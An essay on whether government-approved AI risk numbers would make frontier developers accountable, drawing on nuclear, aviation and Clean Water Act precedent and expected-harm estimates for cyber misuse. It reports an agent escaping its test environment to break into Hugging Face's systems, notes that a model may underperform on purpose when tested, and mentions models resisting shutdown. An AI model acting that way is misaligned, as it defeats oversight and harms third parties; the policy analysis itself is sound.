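# Do Government-Approved AI Risk Numbers Make Developers More Accountable?

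## What it means for a government to approve an AI risk number

A risk number is a stated limit on the probability of a defined harm over a defined period, or on the amount of harm expected over that period. Regulators of dangerous industries have used such limits for decades. British nuclear regulators, for instance, treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant as unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) reviewed such practices and asked whether they would suit frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The harms in question are large, such as a biological attack that a model helped to prepare or a system that escapes human control. People disagree about whether government approval of a number for such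 harms would make developers more accountable or shield them from blame.

A law could, for example, prohibit a developer's activities from creating more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a single event that kills more than 50 people. This invented limit takes its probability from the British nuclear figure and its 50 deaths from Californian law. Before anyone could enforce it, a legislature would have to define the harm, the probability, the period and the developer's activities, and each choice can change how strict the limit is.

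The harm here is death in a single event, which excludes injuries, economic damage and a long series of small accidents. Many regulators set one limit for the risk to an individual and another for accidents that kill a group. A limit's meaning also depends on how many hazards it covers. The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used to limit the risk from each of three rocket-launch hazards (explosive debris, toxic release and blast overpressure) to 30 in a million, counted in expected casualties. In 2016 it replaced these with one limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together. The total permitted risk rose only from 90 to 100 in a million, but someone who compared only the headline figures would think it had more than tripled.

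Regulators disagree about what probability is acceptable, even for accidents of the same size. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million, for transporting dangerous substances in the UK, to 1 in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. Some regulators also make the limit fall faster than the death toll rises. The Dutch nuclear limit is 10⁻⁵/N² per year for an accident with 10 × N deaths, which allows a probability of 1 in 100,000 for ten deaths but only 1 in 10 million for a hundred. An accident ten times larger must therefore be a hundred times less likely. A limit on expected deaths alone would require it to be only ten times less likely.

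Aviation regulators count risk per flight-hour and nuclear regulators per reactor-year. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a twelve-month period might suit AI companies because it matches the business cycle, but they note that building a biological weapon may take several years, so a one-year window could miss the harm.

The last part, the question of whose activity counts, is probably the hardest to define for AI. If the invented limit applies to each developer separately, and five developers each sit exactly at the limit for ten years, the chance of at least one such event is about 1 in 200, assuming independent risks. A limit for the industry as a whole would be a different rule. A court might also ask whether the harm would have happened without the model, but that test alone would include many cases where the model contributed only marginally. Koessler and colleagues therefore consider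 counting only direct effects, which would include an attack by a malicious user and exclude harm to workers whom AI displaces.

For dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, the risk number would include only the increase that the model causes, known as marginal risk. Measuring that increase requires a baseline. If the baseline includes competitors' models, each company can behave recklessly and justify it by saying that the others will too. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers increasingly rely on marginal risk and measure it from inconsistent baselines.

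### Thresholds that are not risk numbers

Most of the thresholds in public discussion of AI safety do not include a probability of harm. Many are capability thresholds, which are levels of ability in a model that trigger safeguards. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023 that paired model capabilities with specific safety measures. A company can use such a threshold to decide when to tighten security without estimating how likely a disaster is, since that also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society has prepared. The labels can be misleading, as when OpenAI called its thresholds "risk thresholds" although it defined them by what a model can do.

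A severity threshold specifies a size of harm but doesn't limit how much risk of that harm the developer may take. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the example of xAI, Elon Musk's company, whose framework covers misuse that causes more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage through weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. The invented limit above would also be a severity threshold if it left out "1 in 10,000 chance per year".

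A threshold for training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is even less directly tied to harm. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations is classed as one that may pose "systemic risk", and its provider takes on extra duties. Compute is easy to measure and can be forecast before training begins, but it is a poor proxy for danger. Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

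### Four forms of approval

Approval, or ratification, is a public act by which a legislature or regulator sets a risk number or accepts one set by a developer. It can take at least four forms, which differ considerably in legal force.

The legislature can write the number into a statute. This is unusual, but the U.S. Congress did something like it in the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act. The Environmental Protection Agency must issue further standards if emission standards for certain sources of carcinogens leave the most exposed person with a lifetime excess cancer risk of 1 in a million or more. Even here, the figure is a trigger for more regulation, and a factory does not break the law merely by exceeding it.

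More often a regulator puts the number in a rule, as the FAA did with its limit for rocket launches. A rule is easier to revise than a statute, which is an advantage when the science is still developing. Some famous numbers have less legal force than a rule. For failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, the FAA's figure is one in a billion per flight-hour. That figure comes from an advisory circular, which explains how a manufacturer can show compliance.

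A regulator can also accept a number that the developer proposes. This makes some sense because the developer knows more about its models than the regulator does. But the developer also has an interest in a lenient number, and two developers might end up with different limits. The value of this approach depends on how closely officials examine the developer's reasoning. Koessler and colleagues mention safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for its purpose, as one way for regulators to obtain that reasoning.

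Finally, a government can announce a number as a goal that binds nobody directly. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses its safety goals when it judges whether to propose new general requirements for power plants. Operators then have to meet those requirements, but not the goals themselves. For accountability, such a goal is very different from a limit on the operator, although a newspaper might describe both as "the government's acceptable risk".

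### Where the law stood at the end of 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm. The definition, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The word "material" may imply some level of likelihood, but the definition doesn't give a figure for it.

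California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* sets out the main duties. A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework that describes, among other things, the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and the safeguards it then applies. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments when it deploys a new frontier model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of models. Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk are unlawful unless the developer made them in good faith and reasonably. Section 22757.15 sets civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer fails to follow its own framework. Only the state's Attorney General can seek these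 penalties. Other provisions protect employees who report dangers.

So California already has a limited version of the accountability that supporters of risk numbers want. The state can hold a developer to a published promise, but the developer writes the promise and can change it without anyone's consent. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

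Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives January 1, 2027 as its starting date. According to the governor's announcement, large developers must publish information about their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like California's, these duties concern disclosure and reporting, and do not cap the probability of catastrophe.

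European law comes somewhat closer to risk numbers. Article 56 of the AI Act calls for risk measures that take account of both severity and probability. Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories commit to risk acceptance criteria, which are written conditions for treating a systemic risk as acceptable. For each such risk, they normally define tiers based on model capabilities, and they may add risk estimates. A signatory could therefore include a probability in its criteria, but the Code does not supply one or require the signatory to do so.

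The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It uses the same threshold of 50 people or $1 billion and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its central standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which a developer meets if its safeguards ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both.

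The bill therefore treats probability as one factor to weigh against benefits, and sets no level of risk that is unacceptable regardless of the benefits. A model with a 1 in 100 chance of killing 50 people might pass if it were expected to bring enough medical progress, while a much safer model of little use might fail. A fixed risk number would set such a level. Koessler and colleagues think that regulators should always weigh benefits when they choose a limit, but they note that, under common guidance, benefits no longer count once an activity's risk is above the unacceptable level.

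The bill would also have private bodies do much of the judging. According to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a developer with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain an independent verification organisation to assess whether its safeguards reach the acceptable level. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license these organisations. Violations would carry penalties of up to $1 million per day. If a model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", the Secretary of Commerce could suspend it, and a developer that disobeyed would face penalties of up to $10 million per day. Developers would have to identify "risk thresholds" in their published frameworks, but these are meant for assessing whether a model has a dangerous capability, so they are capability thresholds in the sense used here. The arrangement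 resembles the third form of approval, except that the official act is licensing the verifier and nobody has to state a number.

The bill had not become law by early December. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that it was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that Obernolte hoped for a November hearing. Since then, the Democrats have won majorities in both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill, possibly without Obernolte, so that it would override only less strict state laws.

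Senate negotiators have discussed a different approach, a duty of care. Companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of certain models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps, but Reuters could not establish what would qualify as "reasonable" (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). Unless the final text defined the word, officials and judges would have to decide the tolerable level of risk case by case, and they might never express it as a probability. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks were at a standstill by the end of September. That month, President Trump and the heads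 of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord that relies largely on measures such as internal and external audits (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*).

Some newer bills go further than these but still don't use a probability. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would ban the release of systems that have certain capabilities, such as being able to keep operating when a human tries to shut them down.

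None of these laws, bills and codes sets a probability of catastrophe that a frontier developer may not exceed. Developers also offer few figures of their own for a government to approve. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that no company expressed its risk tolerance as a product of severity and probability, and almost all scored below 10 percent on defining a tolerance. Government approval of an AI risk number is still a proposal, so most of the evidence about its effects has to come from other industries and general law.

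### Why regulators should set the number and companies should not yet rely on it

Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds, for a reason that is standard in economics. Most of the people who would die in an AI catastrophe are not the company's shareholders or customers, so the company bears only part of the harm it risks and has an incentive to choose a lenient limit. A company that has already spent heavily on a model also has strong reasons to decide, after seeing the risk estimate, that the risk is acceptable. If someone else set the limit beforehand, the company no longer has that option.

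Yet they advise companies to make their decisions mainly by capability thresholds for now. Applying a risk number requires estimating the risk, and estimates for frontier AI are very unreliable. There are few past incidents to learn from, and researchers understand poorly how the models work and why they fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might misuse them. A binding number also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate, and the uncertainty makes that easy. Testing whether a model can give useful instructions for a biological weapon is hard, but much easier than estimating how many people would die as a result.

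Koessler and colleagues propose using the risk number indirectly. A regulator or company first chooses the number as a limit. Analysts then map how a model could lead to the harm, for example by providing biological knowledge that helps a terrorist group acquire a weapon and kill people. From this map they estimate the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and which safeguards would bring it back down. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company tests its models against it. Koessler and colleagues would also allow a direct use of the number, in which an estimate above the limit obliges the company to notify its board or the regulator, or to carry out further tests. They would not let the number alone decide the matter in either use until the estimates improve.

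This is sensible advice for safety management, but it is hard to reconcile with the hope that a number will produce clear violations. If the number only helps to set a capability threshold, the easiest breach for an enforcer to show is a breach of that threshold. The paper is from June 2024, before SB 53 and the European Code existed, and estimation methods may have advanced since. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, from April 2026, still finds that developers most often express acceptable risk through capability thresholds.

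Not everyone thinks the difficulty of estimating risk is a reason to wait. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of expert discussions at the AI Action Summit, records much the same doubts about data and about the many uses of general-purpose systems. It also records the objection that the nuclear industry was still new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. Koessler and colleagues add that companies already accept some level of risk whenever they release a model, whether or not they write that level down.

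### The dispute over accountability

Supporters of approval claim four benefits. Exceeding the approved level of risk would become a violation that an enforcer could prove. Courts would have a settled measure of negligence. Employees who reported a breach could point to a legal limit instead of their own opinion about the danger. Outsiders could compare developers against the same number. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, similarly praised the FRONTIER Act for setting "one public standard" for companies and their verifiers, though that standard contains no number.

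Critics call government approval of a risk number "risk laundering" because it makes a contested danger look legitimate. Experts at the AI Action Summit warned that a probabilistic threshold can conceal the value judgements inside it. A figure such as 1 in 10,000 looks more like a scientific finding than a decision about whose lives to put at risk. Once the government has endorsed the figure, a developer can cite it to the public as proof of safety and, after a disaster, tell a court that it stayed within the limit.

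## Whether exceeding a risk number can be proved

The claim that a risk number creates clear violations depends on four premises:

1. The limit exists before the developer decides what to do.
2. Someone can estimate the developer's risk well enough to compare it with the limit.
3. An outsider, such as a regulator or a campaign group, can show that the risk is above the limit.
4. The developer suffers some consequence when it is.

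Approving a risk number sets a limit in advance, almost by definition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an association of frontier developers, argues that companies create accountability when they set thresholds beforehand, because their safety decisions may otherwise become ad hoc. But the law would also have to specify how to estimate the risk, or a developer whose estimate came out too high could change the method instead of the model.

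The other premises are harder to satisfy. The same brief calls risk thresholds "currently challenging to implement" for much the same reasons that Koessler and colleagues give.

### The Clean Water Act as the best case

American water pollution law nearly satisfies all four premises. Under the Clean Water Act, a factory needs a permit to discharge pollutants into a river. Resources' *Improving Clean Water Act Enforcement* explains that the permit caps the discharge and that a facility that exceeds the cap may face sanctions. The operator samples its own discharge and reports the results. If it breaks a limit, section 505 of the Act allows any citizen whose interests the violation may harm to sue. A court can then order the operator to comply and pay civil penalties to the U.S. Treasury.

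Citizens have brought more enforcement cases under the Clean Water Act than under any other environmental statute, according to *Citizen Litigants Citizen Regulators* by Coplan, a law professor who has represented plaintiffs in such suits. One reason Coplan gives is that violations are easy to prove. Another is that the Act requires a permit for any discharge from a pipe or similar source, however small, whereas the Clean Air Act generally requires one only for sources that emit at least 100 tons of a pollutant a year. In some of the simplest water cases, the plaintiff therefore only has to show that the polluter had no permit, and no numeric limit is involved.

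Where there is a numeric limit, the proof usually comes from the polluter. Thomas (1987) reviewed the first large wave of suits and found that environmental groups relied almost exclusively on the companies' own reports. In a case in the Environmental Law Reporter (1984), such reports documented 234 violations over several years, and the court treated them as admissions. The court did not ask whether the company had acted in good faith, because liability under the Act is strict, so the plaintiff need not show intent or carelessness.

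Some companies then tried to dispute their own figures. One submitted affidavits to show that its reports were probably inaccurate, but the court held that these raised no question of fact (Environmental Law Reporter, 1985). Another court refused to let a company challenge its reports at all, and required the plaintiff to show only that a violation was more likely than not (Environmental Law Reporter, 1986). But a third ruling held that the reports are adequate but not conclusive proof (Environmental Law Reporter, *Student Public Interest Research Group of New Jersey v. AT&T Bell Labs*).

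With evidence like this, plaintiffs can make much of their case by counting how often a limit was exceeded. In *Lower Susquehanna Riverkeeper v. Keystone* (2021), the plaintiffs counted 288 days above a daily limit and 73 months above a monthly average, partly from reports Keystone had filed with Pennsylvania's environmental regulator.

A plaintiff who proves that a limit was exceeded can still lose. In *Conservation Law Foundation, Inc. v. Chelsea Sandwich LLC and Global Companies LLC* (Stearns, 2026), a suit over two oil terminals near Boston Harbor, the operator conceded that it had broken its permits six times at monitoring points inside its facilities. The judge rejected those claims because the water that reached the river was within the limits, so the breaches had not injured the plaintiff's members. He also rejected a claim about a single pH reading from the year before the suit,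 because citizens cannot sue over violations that are wholly in the past. A citizen who sued an AI developer in federal court for exceeding a 1 in 10,000 limit could face both obstacles. A small chance of disaster might not count as the "actual or imminent" injury required, and the developer might have replaced the model before the case began.

The consequences of a violation depend on how the government and private groups enforce the law. Shimshack and Ward (2002) found that fines improve compliance with water pollution limits much more than milder enforcement does, and that inspections add only a little. *Certainty of Punishment*, an analysis of wastewater from chemical plants between 1995 and 2001, found evidence that more certain or more severe punishment can be counterproductive when enforcement is weak. One possible reason is that small penalties weaken a company's own motivation to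 comply.

Citizen suits against polluters are also less common than their fame suggests. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun (2021) found that cases against private entities made up just 18 percent of environmental citizen suits over 16 years, while most suits challenged major policies. *Organized Interests in Private Enforcement* (Gardner, 2025) found that suits under the Clean Water Act depend on organised interest groups. A right to sue over an AI risk number would probably achieve little unless some group had the money and expertise to use it.

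The main lesson of the Act for AI is that its numbers limit something that can be measured. Suppose a permit allows 30 milligrams of a pollutant per litre and a sample contains 45. A second laboratory can test the same bottle, and an inspector can take another sample the next day. The permit doesn't limit the probability that a swimmer falls ill. Officials deal with that uncertainty when they choose the permitted concentration, so the court only has to look at the concentration. A risk number would limit the probability of harm itself, so the court would have to decide whether an uncertain quantity was over the limit.

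### How little a safe record proves

Nobody can directly measure a yearly probability. The closest substitute is to count the years without a disaster, which gives very little information when the disaster is rare.

Suppose a developer's risk of causing a disaster is *p* each year, independent of what happens in other years. The chance of *n* years without a disaster is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A statistician who wants 95 percent confidence can rule out any *p* for which this chance is below 5 percent. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound on *p* of approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So a hundred years without a disaster would show only that the risk was below about 3 percent a year. Confirming that it was below 1 in 10,000 a year would take about 30,000 years without a disaster.

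If five developers pooled their records, they would need only about 6,000 years. But they would have to assume that all five ran the same risk, when the purpose was to find out whether one of them exceeded the legal limit. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, but developers replace their models every few months.

A disaster, by contrast, would be strong statistical evidence that the developer had been above the limit, because a developer exactly at the limit has only about a 0.1 percent chance of causing one within ten years. But by then more than 50 people would have died, and the parties could still dispute whether the model had caused the deaths. A limit that nobody can enforce until then would do little to prevent those deaths.

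Nuclear regulators deal with the same problem by modelling. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which broke a catastrophic failure down into smaller, observable events, assigned each a probability and combined them. Engineers can observe how often a pump fails, even though they can't observe thousands of meltdowns. So a probability isn't useless for regulation just because it comes from a model.

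The method is hard to apply to AI because it needs a fairly complete list of the ways a system can fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that this suits reactors and aircraft, which have well-characterised components, much better than general-purpose AI. A language model works in an open-ended environment, its decision process is opaque, and it can fail in ways that hide the error. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, they report that the field has no consensus on what counts as state-of-the-art risk modelling. Rules such as SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice call for risk assessment but largely leave the method undefined. Two competent analysts could therefore follow the rules, use different methods and disagree about whether a developer had exceeded its number.

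### Calculating expected harm

The most explicit attempt to turn company thresholds into comparable quantities comes from Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, published in July. They estimate the harm from each kind of misuse as

expected harm = *N* × *P* × *h*,

where *N* is the number of attempted attacks in a year, *P* is the probability that an attempt succeeds and *h* is the average harm from a success. An analyst calculates this once for a world without the AI model and once for a world with it. The difference is the harm that the model adds.

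An invented example shows how sensitive the result can be to the success rate of attacks. Suppose that criminals attempt 200 major attacks a year, and that each success costs $500 million. Without the model, 0.1 percent of attempts succeed, so the expected harm is $100 million a year. If the model raises the success rate to 0.3 percent, expected harm rises to $300 million, and the model has added $200 million. If the rate rises to 0.4 percent instead, the model has added $300 million. Under a limit of $250 million in added harm, that tenth of a percentage point determines whether the developer has broken the law.

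An evaluator would need roughly 50,000 test runs to estimate the success rate to within 0.05 percentage points with 95 percent confidence. The cyber evaluations that Anterola and colleagues cite used ten or fifteen runs per model. Even 50,000 runs would show only how often the model succeeds in the test, and the analyst would still have to infer how often criminals would succeed against real companies.

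For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues do estimate the added harm, at $67.9 billion a year for a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that anyone can use through a public interface. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, divide this among ten kinds of attack, and assume how many attacks of each kind the model would add. For phishing and account theft, for example, they start with 80 million attempts a year and assume the model would add 20 percent, or 16 million. If 12 percent of these succeed and each success causes $10,000 in harm, the added harm is $19.2 billion.

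The result depends heavily on who has access. The table shows added harm per year, in billions of dollars, for the central estimate of cybercrime's total cost and for both ends of its 90 percent confidence interval.

| Who can use the model | Total cost $100bn | Total cost $500bn | Total cost $1,000bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | 27.2 | 135.8 | 271.6 |
| Anyone, through a public interface | 13.6 | 67.9 | 135.8 |
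| Anyone, with extra safety filters | 7.9 | 39.3 | 78.7 |
| Vetted customers | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| The developer's own staff | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

Anterola and colleagues compare these figures with a reference point of $1 billion a year. The estimated harm from unrestricted public access exceeds it whichever total cost they assume. They set the benefits of AI for cyber defence to zero, which exaggerates the harm, but even if defenders cancelled all the added phishing, fraud and other low-skill crime, about $18 billion would remain. The public-access figure would fall to $1 billion only if the model added about one sixty-eighth as many attacks as they assume. This suggests that an expected-harm calculation might show that a developer is far above a limit, even if it could not settle a close case.

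I would not expect a court to accept the calculation as proof, however, and Anterola and colleagues don't offer it as such.

The paper calls every parameter its own illustrative assumption, and its figures for the ten kinds of attack were chosen so that the costs would add up to $500 billion. The multipliers for vetted customers and internal use are not based on measurements. A developer's lawyer could challenge any of these inputs.

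One of the inputs already has two competing values. Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 runs, so Anterola and colleagues use a success rate of 60 percent for skilled intrusions. When they instead multiply probabilities for each stage of an attack, taken from earlier ransomware research, they get 8.4 percent. They describe this sevenfold gap as an unresolved question. With the lower rate, the public-access total would fall from $67.9 billion to about $52 billion. Both totals exceed a $1 billion limit, but only the higher one exceeds a limit of $60 billion.

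The total also measures a different kind of harm from the one in current law. SB 53's $1 billion threshold applies to damage from a single incident, whereas the $67.9 billion is a yearly sum, and about 73 percent of it comes from high-volume crimes such as phishing and commodity malware. A model could add tens of billions of dollars in losses from small frauds without causing any event that counts as catastrophic under the statute.

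Anterola and colleagues don't reach a number for biological weapons. The formula is the same, but they know of essentially no successful, sophisticated biological attacks in the modern era from which to estimate its terms. Experts instead have to judge how likely a hypothetical group would be to complete each stage of an attack. An analyst can use breach reports to correct a mistaken cybercrime estimate, but no record exists for checking these judgments.

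The available experiments don't settle whether a model exceeds a risk number. In Anthropic's trials, access to Claude Opus 4 improved participants' scores for written protocols by a factor of 1.82. For Opus 4.5 the factor was 1.97, just below the warning level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and Anthropic reported no confidence intervals, so these differences may be noise. A model may also deliberately perform worse if it detects that it is being tested.

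Anterola and colleagues can therefore only describe what a future biological threshold might look like. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, especially the stages that need physical materials or hands-on skill, and a simulation would combine their estimates. The threshold would apply if, for example, the chance of success doubled at the 90th percentile of the simulated results. The expert estimates for those stages do not exist yet. Biological attack is one of the main reasons for wanting a limit on mass deaths, so their absence leaves a serious gap in the argument that violations would be clear.

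### Central estimates and cautious estimates

People who accepted the same model and evidence could still disagree about which figure to compare with the limit, because a risk analysis normally produces a range of possible values. The law could use the middle of that range or a cautious value such as the 95th percentile, which the analyst thinks the true value has a 5 percent chance of exceeding.

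Suppose the limit is the invented $250 million a year, and the analyst's median estimate of the added harm is $200 million, with a 95th percentile of $600 million. The developer complies if the rule uses the median, but its risk is more than twice the limit if the rule uses the 95th percentile. The term "central estimate" is ambiguous because it could mean the median or the mean. If the uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, a skewed shape common in risk analysis, the mean in this example is almost exactly the $250 million limit.

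The range can be just as wide with real test results. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the simulated network attack in 2 of 10 runs, a success rate of 20 percent with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 56 percent. In the calculation by Anterola and colleagues, skilled attacks on businesses contribute $30 billion multiplied by this success rate. The observed rate gives $6 billion, while the ends of the interval give about $0.9 billion and $17 billion. If a law limited this category to $10 billion, whether the limit was exceeded would depend on which of these values was used, even if everyone accepted the other assumptions.

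The choice also affects what developers do. Under a median rule, a developer has little reason to reduce its uncertainty, since a wide range and a narrow one count the same if they have the same median. Under a 95th-percentile rule, the wider range gives a higher risk figure. A developer could then lower its figure by running more tests, which is desirable, or by persuading its analysts to express more confidence than they should. The second possibility is one reason it matters who makes the estimate.

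A legislature could avoid some of these disputes by defining exceedance as an estimate above the limit, produced by a specified method and taken at a specified percentile. An enforcer could then prove the violation from a document. This would show that the estimate was too high, not that the danger was, but courts may accept it if the law clearly says it is enough.

### Two tests of existing law

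Two events in 2026 show how enforcement can fail when a law relies on companies' own frameworks and on incident categories. Neither involved a risk number, so the question is whether one would have helped.

In February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Chief executive Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that this category required safeguards against a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. If so, OpenAI violated SB 53, a Californian law that requires developers to follow their own frameworks.

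OpenAI disputed the claim, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The company called its own framework's wording "ambiguous" and said that the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber capability was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for long periods. It had included this explanation in the model's accompanying safety report. OpenAI also said that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on proxy tests and internal experts' judgement. The Midas Project replied that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for autonomous tasks, and that the company should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

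A risk number would have removed the argument about whether one condition or two triggered the safeguards, but OpenAI and the Midas Project would probably have argued about the risk estimate instead. OpenAI could have said that limited autonomy kept the risk below 1 in 10,000, and the Midas Project could have said that the proxy tests did not support such a low figure. Nolan's account contains no evidence that would have settled this. A clearer capability threshold would have been more useful. If the framework had plainly required the safeguards for every model in the "high" cyber category, an investigator would only have had to check whether the model was in that category and whether the safeguards were in place.

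The second event was more serious. In July, an agent powered by OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to a letter from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general, which relies on public reporting, OpenAI had run the test without the classifiers that normally block high-risk cyber activity. The agent exploited a software vulnerability to reach the internet and carried out more than 17,000 actions over several days. OpenAI identified its own models as responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI.

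The incident apparently fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* does list a model that deliberately evades its developer's safeguards among the incidents that a company must report. But an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee notes that amendments had narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in harm. The 15 attorneys general, who did not include California's, told OpenAI that it might have violated other state and federal laws, including those on consumer protection and data privacy. They demanded that it preserve documents and stop such tests until it could run them responsibly.

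A risk number might have covered the test if the law had defined the developer's activities to include internal evaluations, but it would still have been hard to prove that OpenAI exceeded the number. The intrusion showed that OpenAI's controls were weaker than the company had believed, but it did not kill 50 people or show how likely a similar escape would be to do so. An expected-harm estimate made beforehand could easily have missed this danger. Anterola and colleagues put the added cyber harm from a model that only the developer's staff can use at under $10 million a year, because their calculation covers people who misuse or steal a model, not a model that breaks out during a test.

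In August, after the incident, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents, including conduct that could bypass another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This proposal did not involve a probability either. A rule like this would have addressed the Hugging Face case more directly than a risk number, because investigators can use logs and witnesses to establish whether a developer monitored its agents.

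### Enforcing the number through proxies and filings

Supporters of a risk number can answer much of this by pointing out that nobody needs to observe the probability itself if the law requires developers to estimate it, file the estimate and keep to measurable conditions that the estimate depends on.

The Clean Water Act gives some support to a duty to file. In the oil terminal case, Stearns held that citizens could sue over failures to monitor and report, even though he had rejected their claims about limits inside the facilities. He reasoned that without accurate reports, pollution might go undetected and people who used the river could not know whether it was clean. The same reasoning could apply to a developer that released a model without an estimate, left out a required scenario or concealed a test result. An enforcer could prove any of these failures without knowing the true risk.

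A filed estimate would also contain assumptions that events can contradict. If OpenAI had filed an estimate of 1 in 1,000 for the yearly chance of an escape from its test environment, an escape in the first year would have been strong evidence that the figure was too low. The law could then require the company to stop similar tests and submit a new estimate. Regulators wouldn't have to wait for a catastrophe, because smaller failures happen more often and provide evidence sooner.

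Some of the safeguards can also be measured. In the cyber calculation, a developer could bring the added harm below $1 billion only by cutting dangerous access to about 1.5 percent of what it would be if the model were public. Auditors could test how often the developer's identity checks accept impostors, how often users defeat the model's refusals and how well the company protects the model from theft. Anterola and colleagues describe the 1.5 percent figure as a target for such audits and stress that they have not shown that any existing safeguard meets it.

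Anterola and colleagues also propose a simpler proxy that doesn't depend on the dollar figures. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model completed the 32-step network attack at a rate statistically distinguishable from zero, with a fixed computing budget and a number of runs chosen in advance. Claude Opus 4.6 completed the attack in none of 10 runs, GPT-5.5 in 2 and Mythos Preview in 6. The fixed budget is important because models succeed more often with more computation. The test requires the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero, but with the method they use, a single success is always enough for that. A regulator who didn't want one lucky run to trigger stronger safeguards would have to require more successes.

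Another of their proposals, for AI that speeds up AI research, can be checked largely by arithmetic. It would apply if a company's models improved at least five times faster than an earlier trend for at least three months. Using scores from Anthropic's version of a capability index, they find that Mythos Preview improved on the company's earlier models at about 2.7 times the trend, which is below the threshold. An outsider with the scores and release dates can repeat this calculation, although a company might delay a release to avoid exceeding the threshold. The result doesn't directly measure the probability of harm.

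Proxies like these still need a law to enforce them. Anterola and colleagues call their cyber threshold "verifiable now but not yet enforceable" because no existing body can compel the necessary audits and penalise a company that fails a shared standard. Outsiders would also have trouble gathering evidence under California's current law. CalMatters' *SB 53* notes that incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use are exempt from the state's public-records law. Clean Water Act plaintiffs, by contrast, build their cases mainly from the polluters' own reports.

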